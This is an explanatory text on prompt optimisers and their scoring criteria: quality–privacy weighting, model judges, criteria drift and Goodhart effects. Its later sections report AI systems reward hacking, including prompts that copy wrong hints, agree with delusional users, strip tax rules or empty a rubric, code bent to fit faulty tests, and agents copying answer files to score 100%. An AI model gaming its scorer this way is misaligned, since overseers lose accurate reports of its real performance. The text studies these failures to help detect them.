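The invented poem "Gravel eats lantern / spoon and ladder drink thunder / turnip folds window" would pass most or all of the checks for almost any location, season and mood. None of the checks tests whether a poem makes sense, suits its season or conveys the mood, which a reader would care about.

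Rules can also reject good work. The tutorial's first, simpler check gives 0 to any poem that names the season, and it matches the name even inside longer words. If the season is "fall", a poem that mentions "falling snow" scores 0.

GEPA's prompt instructs the model to include a concrete seasonal image, a detail of the location and one small, observable moment, none of which the checks measure. GPT-5.4 probably took these requirements from its general knowledge of haiku, and they may well improve the poems. But a prompt without them could score just as well, so the search did not favour keeping them.

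### Adding several measurements together

PUPA, the benchmark on keeping private details from an outside model, needs at least two measurements, one of answer quality and one of leakage. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, built it from 901 real requests to ChatGPT. When GPT-4o mini received the original requests, its answers scored 88.2 for quality, but every private detail leaked. When the private details were blacked out, nothing leaked, but quality fell to 77.2.

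The version of PUPA that GEPA's inventors used takes the average of answer quality $Q$ and privacy $P$, where $P$ is the share of private details that did not leak. More generally, with a weight $w$ on quality, the score is

$$S = wQ + (1-w)P$$

Dumitrescu and colleagues published both parts for GEPA's prompt and for the one written by their own optimiser, ReAPO, with GPT-4.1 mini as the task model. The table shows how the total changes with the weight.

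| | GEPA's prompt | ReAPO's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| Privacy | 93.9 | 88.9 |
| Total, 25% weight on quality | 93.4 | 90.1 |
| Total, 50% weight on quality | 93.0 | 91.4 |
| Total, 75% weight on quality | 92.5 | 92.6 |
| Total, 90% weight on quality | 92.2 | 93.3 |

ReAPO's prompt scores 1.8 points higher than GEPA's on quality and 5.0 points lower on privacy. If quality has weight $w$ and privacy has weight $1-w$, ReAPO's prompt has the higher total when $1.8w > 5.0(1-w)$, or when $w$ is above about 0.74. A hospital would probably choose GEPA's prompt, and a company that mostly sends harmless requests might choose ReAPO's. The weights don't matter when one prompt scores higher on both, as ReAPO's did when Dumitrescu and colleagues ran the same two prompts on Qwen3.5-9B.

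Equal weights on quality and privacy can make a crude solution look good. Blacking out every private detail gives a total of 88.6. The best optimised system in *PAPILLON* scored 85.5 for quality and leaked 7.5% of the details, which gives 89.0, hardly any better. A 75% weight on quality widens the gap, to 82.9 against 87.3. Scoring a few simple, extreme systems before starting a search helps catch this problem, because if one of them nearly wins, the weights probably don't express what the developer wants.

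A sum also lets a gain in one part offset a loss in another. Optimisation raised the quality score of a system with a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, from 41.2 to 58.0, but it also raised leakage from 27.8% to 39.3%. With equal weights, that counts as an improvement of about 2.7 points. A developer who could not accept the extra leakage should set a limit instead, for example the highest quality with no more than 10% leakage. Under that rule, GEPA's prompt in the table is the better choice, because it leaks 6.1% and ReAPO's leaks 11.1%.

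The way each part is measured also contains hidden weights. PUPA counts private details, so a company's name matters as much as a person's. It counts only details on a list, although a rare job and a small town can identify someone without a name. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) therefore added an estimate of how anonymous the person in the request remains. Its formula for the optimiser's score has no separate term for listed details, and leakage of those details fell from 29.1 to 11.0 with Llama-3.2-3B but rose with the Qwen models.

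Many developers take a plain average of all their checks, as Dumitrescu and colleagues did for their business tasks, to avoid choosing weights. But a plain average still gives every check equal weight, so splitting one check into three triples its influence.

However the parts are weighted, the optimiser model should receive their separate scores as well as the total. On PUPA, with GPT-4.1 mini writing the prompts, ReAPO scored 84.2% when given only the total and 91.4% when given quality and leakage separately. With Claude Opus 4.6 writing the prompts, it scored 93.3% from the total alone, so a strong optimiser model can sometimes infer the parts from the outputs.

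### Model judges and how often people agree with them

No program can measure the quality of an answer on PUPA, so a model judge does it. Developers usually give a judge a rubric, a written description of what each grade requires. A judge that answers one narrow yes-or-no question per criterion is easier to check than one that gives an overall mark, because a person can see which criterion it got wrong.

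The quality judge in *PAPILLON* compares the system's answer with the one ChatGPT originally gave. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so the program runs the comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. If the two verdicts conflict, it treats the answers as equal, which is enough for a pass. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it also raises scores when the judge is inconsistent.

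Li, Raghuram and colleagues checked this judge against paid volunteers on 50 pairs of answers. The volunteers agreed with 70.8% of its decisions to fail the system's answer and 65.4% of its decisions to pass it, or 34 of the 50 overall. They agreed 86% of the time with a second judge that looked for leaked details, and most of their disagreements with that judge were over false alarms, the safer kind of error. The volunteers saw the judge's score and said whether they agreed with it, which probably raised the figure.

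The difference between the two judges is expected, because whether a request contains a certain name is nearly a matter of fact, while which of two emails is better is partly a matter of taste. Agreement on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of agreement on another, even with the same model and users.

A judge may also give higher grades than they deserve to long answers, or to answers written in its own style. Either bias can distort a comparison between a small model and a large one, particularly if the judge comes from the same family as one of them. A developer can check for length bias by comparing the judge's grades with human grades on short and long answers separately, and for style bias by trying a judge from another company.

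### How a judge's errors shrink a real gain

An imperfect judge makes real improvements look smaller. Let $q$ be the share of outputs that people would call good. Suppose the judge fails a share $c$ of the bad outputs, which is its catch rate, and wrongly fails a share $f$ of the good ones. The share that passes is

$$s = q(1-f) + (1-q)(1-c) = (1-c) + q\,(c-f)$$

If a better prompt raises $q$ by 10 points, the measured score rises by only $10(c-f)$ points.

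Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, measured both rates on two tasks: extracting facts from transcripts of doctor-patient calls without identifying the patient, and writing product descriptions from Amazon reviews. Two of the researchers graded every output by hand. They compared their grades with a set of automatic checks, some written in code and others performed by a model judge.

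| Task | Bad outputs the checks caught ($c$) | Good outputs the checks rejected ($f$) | Measured gain for a real gain of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical transcripts | 33% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Product descriptions | 73% | 39% | 3.4 |

The gain shrinks while the random error in the score stays about the same size, so an optimiser needs more examples to detect the gain. The number needed grows roughly with $1/(c-f)^2$, so the product descriptions need about 9 times as many examples and the transcripts about 19 times as many. Many searches that find no improvement may have failed because the judge was weak, not because the model had no room to improve.

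This calculation assumes that the judge makes the same errors whatever the prompt. That may not hold during a search, because the optimiser keeps whatever the judge passes, including kinds of bad output that the judge doesn't recognise.

### Optimising the judge's own prompt

A judge is a model with a prompt, so developers can optimise that prompt as well. People grade a sample of outputs, and their grades serve as the answer key that the original task lacked. The judge's success criterion is agreement with those grades.

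Shankar and colleagues built a tool called EvalGen that does a simple version of this. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several versions of a check for each one. Meanwhile the user marks outputs good or bad. EvalGen then keeps the version of each check that best matches the user's marks, as measured by

$$A = \frac{2\,c\,(1-f)}{c + (1-f)}$$

$A$ is high only when the checks catch most bad outputs and pass most good ones. A check that fails every output catches all the bad ones, but $1-f$ is then 0, so $A$ is also 0.

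EvalGen produced the results in the table above from only 16 graded outputs per task. An earlier, fully automatic tool had the same error rates on the transcripts but needed five checks to EvalGen's three. On the product descriptions, it caught 49% of the bad outputs and EvalGen caught 73%, with the same rate of false alarms. One reason may be that some of the automatic tool's checks were unrealistic. For instance, it searched for fixed phrases such as "never order" to find negative comments, while EvalGen had a model judge whether the description was entirely positive.

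Choosing between versions of a check only works if one of them is right. Some of the nine practitioners who tried EvalGen were puzzled that their marks made no difference. GPT-4 had misinterpreted their criterion, so every version of the check contained the same error. An optimiser such as GEPA could do more, because it can use disagreements between people and the judge to rewrite the judge's prompt. In the customer-reply example, staff might reject replies that promise a refund before anyone has looked at the order, while the judge passes them for being helpful. An optimiser model can use a few of those cases to add the missing rule to the rubric. Several of the practitioners asked for something like this.

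### How many human grades a judge needs

If a judge agrees with people 85% of the time, the margin of error on that figure depends on the number of graded outputs:

| Graded outputs | Margin of error (95%), in points |
|---|---|
| 16 | ±17 |
| 50 | ±10 |
| 200 | ±5 |
| 1,000 | ±2 |

A judge's accuracy is hardest to measure on the rarer kind of output, which here is the bad ones. Shankar and colleagues graded 84 medical outputs, of which 27 were bad, so the judge's 33% catch rate could be off by about 18 points either way. If only one output in ten is bad, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 bad ones, which is too few to measure the catch rate well. It is more efficient to look for outputs that are probably bad and have people grade those too.

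Selection noise also affects judges, so the grades need to be split into training, validation and test sets like any other examples. Two people should also grade some of the same outputs, because a judge can't be expected to agree with one person much more often than another person does.

The company could start writing a rubric with about 20 graded replies. A few hundred, including at least 50 bad ones, would show whether the judge is good enough to use in a search. That is fewer than the 600 labels in the previous section's cost example, and the judge can then grade any number of new replies. But the company will need more grades whenever the character of the replies changes, and an optimiser tries to change it.

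### Criteria that change when people see the outputs

Practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study worked on a task with a short, clear instruction to extract up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Most of them still changed their criteria while grading, which the researchers call criteria drift.

Some practitioners added new criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entries to be proper nouns. Practitioners also disagreed about what the instruction not to extract hashtags meant. One thought that "#Nike" in a tweet should produce nothing, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same check, which searched for the symbol and so suited only the second.

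Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing outputs, because people need criteria to grade but discover those criteria by grading. They compare this to teachers who adjust a marking scheme after reading some of the essays. They also doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since new outputs keep raising new questions. The evidence comes from sessions of about an hour with nine volunteers who were already interested in the problem, so it can't show how long the criteria would keep changing in ordinary work.

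Some of these changes, such as accepting "most" instead of "all", may better state what the person wanted, or they may lower the standard to what the model could manage. This matters when comparing models. A developer who writes the criteria while reading only a small model's outputs may excuse its usual faults and include no rule about the things a larger model does better. The like-for-like gap would then look smaller than it is. Grading a mixture of outputs from both models, without knowing which model wrote each one, would reduce the problem.

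An optimiser needs a criterion that stays fixed, or the scores from different rounds can't be compared. A workable compromise is to fix the criterion for one search, then read the winning prompt's outputs and revise the criterion if necessary. After a revision, the seed prompt and the best candidates should be rescored before the next search.

### A hard case: judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. There is no right answer to look up, and carrying out both projects would take months, so the experts' preference has to serve as the answer key, even though experts sometimes barely agree with one another.

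Baig and colleagues first had to make that key reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each group of proposals. At first their preferences agreed 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a revised judgment, others who had not been in the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points raised agreement further. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would match its key 77% of the time.

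The discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. In 23%, the researchers expected different results from an experiment. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, or combined them differently, so they were disagreeing about the $w$ in a weighted sum.

The best model in the main test, Claude Fable 5, matched the key 60% of the time. This is only just better than chance, since a model guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun of the benchmark with newer models, which scored near chance. General ability has risen quickly over the same period, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better judge on this kind of question.

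Two faults account for part of the failure. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, against the rubric's instructions. Hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points, but with only 18 such pairs, that is about three more correct answers.

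The rubric raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60%. Adding examples of the researchers' earlier judgments had mixed effects. Moonshot's Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. Models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as judging by which techniques a researcher tended to like. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but a developer can't assume that more guidance makes a better judge.

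An optimiser that used such a judge to improve a prompt for writing proposals would learn very little from each comparison. A judge that picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time gives only 20 more right answers than wrong ones per 100 comparisons. For an expert who is right 77% of the time, the margin is 54, and the optimiser would need about a seventh as many comparisons to detect the same difference.

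### When the result can be measured

AI systems do much better at research when each attempt produces a score that everyone accepts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt's score with less than half the computation, although the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient.

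The same holds for work on AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Apart from the score, these studies differ from TASTE because their agents could try an idea, see the result and try again, whereas a judge of proposals has only the text. A prompt search with a good criterion differs from one without in the same way. A language model can produce plenty of ideas in both cases, but it needs a reliable score to discard the bad ones.

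frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people should hand over the tasks with a checkable number and spend the time they save on the rest, including the design of new measurements. Someone still has to decide which numbers are worth raising. For the company's replies, that decision might be whether a fast, polite answer is worth more than a slower one that solves the problem, and no amount of searching over prompts will settle it.

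## What goes wrong when the criterion is an imperfect stand-in

The company's model judge may give higher scores to long replies, or to replies that use certain phrases. An optimiser keeps whichever prompt scores best, so it can make the replies worse while the score rises. A larger validation set does not help, because the judge makes the same mistake on every example.

### Systematic error and Goodhart's law

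The measured score of a prompt $\pi$ on $n$ examples has three parts:

$$\hat S(\pi) = V(\pi) + b(\pi) + \varepsilon$$

$V(\pi)$ is the true value of the prompt's outputs, and $b(\pi)$ is the systematic error, the average amount by which the scorer overrates or underrates them. The random error $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $n$ grows, but $b(\pi)$ stays the same.

Suppose that prompt A's replies are really worth 70 points and prompt B's are worth 66, but B's replies are longer and the judge adds 6 points for length. The judge's scores then average 70 and 72. If the difference between the two scores varies from message to message with a standard deviation of 20 points, the search picks the worse prompt, B, this often:

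| Messages scored | Unbiased judge | Judge that adds 6 points for length |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16% | 69% |
| 100 | 2% | 84% |
| 400 | under 0.01% | 98% |
| 1,600 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

More data makes the mistake rare with the unbiased judge and nearly certain with the biased one.

The judge's error matters only if it differs between prompts. A judge that added 6 points to every reply would still put prompt A ahead by 4, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

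This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Length may be a fair sign of quality in replies written by staff, because those who take more care tend to write more. But an optimiser rewarded for length can make replies longer without improving them.

### Why a stronger optimiser can make it worse

A longer search finds more of whatever raises the score, including candidates that exploit the scorer's mistakes. Suppose one candidate in a hundred contains a trick that raises the measured score by 20 points but lowers the true value by 10, and no candidate without the trick gains as much as 20. The search will then keep the trick whenever it finds it. The chance of finding it is 10% with 10 candidates, 63% with 100, and 95% with 300.

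More search isn't always harmful. If true quality and the scorer's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance across candidates, about half of the winner's measured lead is real, however many candidates there are. True quality then keeps rising with more search, though more slowly than the score. The danger is greatest when the scorer's largest errors favour bad outputs. Wahi also notes that if an exploit is close to the seed prompt, a small edit is enough to reach it.

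### Early evidence from feedback loops

Models can exploit a score without a prompt optimiser. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task, and it is called "in-context" when the model's weights do not change. Alexander Pan and colleagues and, separately, Jane Pan and colleagues published studies of in-context reward hacking in 2024. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Jane Pan and colleagues had one model rewrite essays while another graded each version and suggested improvements. Both models had the same rubric, and people graded the essays separately as a check. The loop came to exploit the judge without any instruction to do so. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) traces the problem to loops in which one model both writes and judges, since the model can learn to write what it tends to score highly.

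Newer models still have this problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases for their programs and let them revise the code. Even the latest models it tried often changed their code to fit the wrong tests. Training on such cases reduced the problem but did not remove it.

When a model exploits an imperfect criterion in a conversation, the damage may be limited to one essay or program. But a prompt optimiser writes the exploit into instructions that the task model then follows on every later input.

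### Optimisers that exploited the score

The most direct experiment on prompt optimisers is in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), which ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. The task model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, and the optimiser was one of three large commercial models.

| Task | What the score rewarded | The exploit |
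|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, half of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer | The hinted answer if there was a hint, otherwise the correct one | Copy the hint |
| Replies to users with delusional beliefs | Agreement if the user's history showed great trust in AI, otherwise sensible advice | Agree with trusting users |
| Linking two words through common phrases, then criticising the result | A model judge's opinion of the links, formed after reading the criticism | Leave out the criticism |

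GEPA generally raised the measured score and lowered the true one. The multiple-choice task used six kinds of hint, from a fake grading program to a remark about which answer the user preferred. The best prompt for each kind had a measured score of 0.86 to 0.90 and a true score of 0.38 to 0.40. With these prompts, the task model gave the hinted wrong answer 94% to 100% of the time.

These results show that an optimiser can find exploits, but not how often it would do so unprompted. The optimiser models seemed reluctant to suggest cheating, so most runs told them to look for ways to cheat. On the multiple-choice task, that instruction raised the final measured score by 0.06. On the word-chain task, showing the optimiser high-scoring answers from a copy of the task model trained by reinforcement learning raised the measured score by another 0.18.

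*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes failures Wahi saw while running prompt optimisers for months on contract review and code assessment. One task was to find and explain faulty contract clauses, and a model judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge gave too much weight to certain terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of those terms, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying faulty clauses.

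Two of Wahi's other cases had flaws outside the judge:

- A bug had marked some faulty contracts as acceptable, including one without required tax clauses. The system correctly reported the missing clauses and lost points for it, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.
- An optimiser working on a judge's own prompt replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the scoring program silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. That happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real grades, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the empty rubric won.

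Wahi's report is based on one person's systems, which nobody else can inspect. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each result comes from a single run. The report is good evidence that such failures happen, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Flaws like these may be common in untested judges. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Muse Spark 1.1 wrote rubrics and used them to grade its own text and expert human writing. It gave its own text 7.6 on average and the experts' text 3.4. An optimiser then revised the prompt that generated the rubrics, using the human text as the known better answer, and the averages became 2.7 for the model's text and 5.0 for the experts'. A developer who had optimised a writing prompt against the original rubrics would have moved the model further from expert writing.

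### Improving one kind of question and harming another

A score can be accurate and still cause harm if it covers only part of the job. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, studied questions that contain a false assumption, such as what year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. A good answer corrects the assumption. They used GEPA to improve a plain question-answering prompt for Gemini 3 Flash, once with only these questions and once with ordinary questions as well. The table shows the percentage of answers that a model judge gave top marks on a set of questions about cancer. The last column combines the results for both kinds of question, weighted by their estimate that about 13% of real questions contain a false assumption.

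| Prompt | Questions with a false assumption | Ordinary questions | Realistic mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29 | 100 | 91 |
| GEPA, tuned on false assumptions only | 97 | 21 | 31 |
| GEPA, tuned on both kinds | 50 | 96 | 90 |

When the prompt was tuned only on questions with false assumptions, the model wrongly corrected 15% of the ordinary questions and unnecessarily hedged its answers to another 60%. The tuned prompt would beat the plain one overall only if more than about 54% of users' questions contained a false assumption.

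The likely cause is that Gemini is bad at checking assumptions. When Wang and colleagues asked it directly, without documents, whether 116 true assumptions about cancer were true, it accepted only 38. A prompt that makes such a model check every assumption will lead it to reject many true ones. A small model, Gemma 4 E4B, had the same problem. Tuning on false assumptions raised the share of its answers that got top marks from 3% to 62% on questions with false assumptions, but lowered it from 100% to 64% on ordinary questions.

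The damage depended on the task. On a set of real search queries, the same kind of tuning hardly changed Gemini's results on either type of question. When Gemini could also search the web, tuning raised its score by 12 points on questions with false assumptions and lowered it by 15 points on ordinary questions.

A side effect may go unnoticed if no score measures it. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to improve Qwen3-8B at noughts and crosses. The model became stronger, but its play became repetitive. In 200 games against a simple opponent, it played 96 different games with the original prompt and only 6 with GEPA's. This repetition doesn't matter if the aim is to win, but it would matter in a practice partner. Similarly, the GEPA prompt for MATH-500 that Giummarra and colleagues tested removed the written explanation that a student might want.

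### Helping the worst-served group

Developers who want a prompt to work for everyone often measure accuracy on the group with the lowest score. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found that gains on this measure can be too high, too low or limited to one model. They used Gemma 3 12B to detect toxic comments grouped by the identity mentioned, contradictions between sentences grouped by genre, and toxic comments in six languages. For each task they compared the seed prompt with 20 to 36 others. Most came from optimisers such as GEPA and EvoPrompt, and eleven were one-line edits that only made the model more or less strict. They scored prompts by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the two labels.

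On the identity groups, the best of 36 prompts raised the lowest group's score by 1.9 points, less than the average of 2.7 points expected from luck alone. Many of the prompts changed the model's behaviour, mainly by making it stricter or more lenient, but none significantly improved balanced accuracy overall. On contradictions, the best gain was 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected from luck, so that gain was probably real.

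On the six languages, the measure understated a real improvement. Amharic had the lowest score with the seed prompt, 72.1%. One GEPA prompt raised it by 6.1 points, which left German as the lowest group at about 74.5%. The measure therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Unlike the false gain on identity groups, this error would remain with unlimited data, because the measure excludes a group's further gains once another group has the lowest score.

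Four prompts produced significant gains for the group that had started lowest. Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B, whose accuracy with the seed prompt was about the same as Gemma's. None of the gains held on either model, and three of the eight results were significant losses. Luck in choosing the prompts could make a gain disappear on another model but would not normally turn it into a clear loss, so these prompts were probably fitted to Gemma's particular mistakes.

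They recommend reporting the change for the group that started lowest as well as the change in the minimum. They also recommend running the prompt on another model, which cost them less than $2.50 per benchmark. Four gains are a small sample, but the analysis is unusually open. They published 18 predictions before collecting the data and reported that nine failed.

### Checking with something the optimiser did not use

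A developer can use one judge for the search and another for the final check. In the earlier example, a second judge that added only 1 point for length would score A at 70 and B at 67, which would reveal the mistake. A second judge with the same preference for length would not reveal it, so a different kind of check is safer, such as known answers, code tests or human grades.

Even a small share of known answers can help. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model's weights using another model's yes-or-no judgements as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the trained model had learned to make the evaluator answer "yes" to wrong solutions. Training stayed stable when the evaluator had the correct answer for just 1% of the problems. A prompt search could mix in known answers in the same way.

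Held-out examples don't rule out shortcuts if the same flawed judge scores them. *P^2O* (2026) argues that GEPA finds real strategies, not shortcuts, because a candidate must also improve on examples the optimiser model has not seen. This is a good argument against memorised answers, but it doesn't apply to a rule such as "begin with the judge's favourite terms", which raises scores on new examples too.

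The final prompt can also retain memorised material. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a command-line agent grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and to 195 after the next. It contained details that apparently came from particular training tasks, and the prompt from the first set hurt performance on later tasks.

Improving the judge helps, but only partly. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, revised rubrics to make them harder to exploit, and the share of exploitative answers that received high scores fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Wahi tried rewriting a code judge's rubric over four rounds and made no progress. Making the judge write its reasons before its score worked better, but only increased the number of projects on which it matched the reference score from 25 to 28 of 54.

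### Limits on length and edits

Limiting a prompt's length or the number of changes per round makes it harder to store many details from the training examples, but does little against a simple exploit. Biddulph and Carroll cut one cheating prompt from 742 characters to 208, and its measured score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. The short version still included the instruction to follow the fake grading program "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy". Wahi notes more generally that limiting text does not limit behaviour, because one line can greatly change a model's answers.

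Penalising prompt length can also rule out good prompts. On the contradiction task, Marchenko and Somov simulated choosing the final prompt under different rules. An average of 75% of the simulated choices led to a significant improvement on the test set without a length penalty, but none did with one. A limit on the number of copied examples, or a search for text shared with the training set, would target memorisation more directly.

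### Separate criteria and human review

Scoring each criterion separately reveals trade-offs that a single score hides. The false-assumption study would have looked like a great success if Wang and colleagues had measured only the questions they were trying to improve. Adding ordinary questions to the search prevented most of the harm but also removed most of the gain. Another option would be to limit the loss on ordinary questions, perhaps to 2 points, much like the limit on leaked details in the previous section. Either approach works only for side effects that somebody has thought to measure.

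People can notice the others by reading outputs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises never relying on a model judge alone for high-stakes decisions. The human grading used to test the judge in the previous section should also cover outputs from the winning prompt, because the optimiser may have found a kind of bad answer that the seed prompt never produced. In the example of prompts A and B, people would need to compare about 200 pairs of replies to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference. That is practical once at the end of a search but not for every candidate. Reading even a few outputs can reveal a crude failure, and a human check caught Wahi's empty rubric.

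### Keeping the scorer out of reach

An optimiser or task model that can open files may find the test answers. Some of Wahi's agents worked in folders that held results from earlier tests, and they scored 100% on 47 contract cases by copying the expected answers from those files. The same system scored 68.1% without access to files. The cheating came to light because one case wrongly expected the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest analysis would do that, so a perfect score meant the agent had seen the answers. Wahi now adds impossible cases on purpose.

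Restricting tools is a sound precaution and usually has few drawbacks. Dumitrescu and colleagues, for example, gave their agent ReAPO no way to run code. But an optimiser can still learn what a judge scores highly, because it needs scores and feedback to work, and the optimiser that copied terms the judge scored highly had no tools.

### Can people read the exploit?

When a model learns to cheat through training, the cheating is stored in billions of weights that nobody can read directly. A prompt is text, so a person may be able to see the exploit and delete it. Biddulph and Carroll tested this by comparing GEPA's prompts with versions of the task model trained by reinforcement learning on the same flawed scores. In the trained models, they looked for the exploit in the reasoning written before each answer. Among models that cheated often, GEPA's prompts stated the strategy more consistently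 than the trained models' reasoning did. One prompt told the model to repeat any earlier answer in the conversation, even if it was wrong.

They then had another model remove only the cheating instructions. The measured score fell, the true score rose and the task model cheated less. Shortening the prompts also made them easier to check. In all three tasks, they could cut more than half the text while keeping the exploit visible and at least 95% of the measured score.

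This is an advantage over training, but the experiment favoured it. Most optimiser models were told to write down cheating strategies, although a smaller comparison suggested that prompts were also easier to check without that instruction. The model that edited the prompts was told which exploit to look for, which a developer facing an unknown flaw would not know. The exploits were also simple enough to carry out without reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll expect prompts to have a smaller advantage over written reasoning on complicated exploits.

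Reading a prompt may fail to reveal an exploit for several reasons:

- The task model may already behave badly without instructions. In an early version of the word-chain task, it rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt, so the optimiser had no need to mention it.
- The wording may encourage the exploit indirectly. Calling the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the fake grading program more often. Telling it to use words like "Quantum" and "RFID" led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience.
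- Two reasonable instructions may conflict. One prompt banned weak links between words and also required every chain to be three words long, so the model used weak links without admitting it.
- The prompt may show the bad behaviour in worked examples without describing it.
- The prompt may be unreadable. GEPA writes ordinary sentences, but some other methods search directly over tokens and can produce effective prompts that look like nonsense.

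An exploit can also look like good advice. "Explain the answer fully" or "use the standard legal terms" would seem sensible to a reviewer who did not know that the judge overrated length or certain terms. In the customer-reply example, a reviewer could not tell from prompt B's wording that its replies were worth 4 points less than A's.

A reader who understands every instruction in a prompt may not predict how the task model will respond to it. In Wahi's system, a second model reviewed each proposed change before the system applied it. Six of the changes it approved lowered the pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%. Prompts therefore need testing as well as reading, and to catch an exploit that raises the score, the test has to use a different measure from the one the optimiser used.
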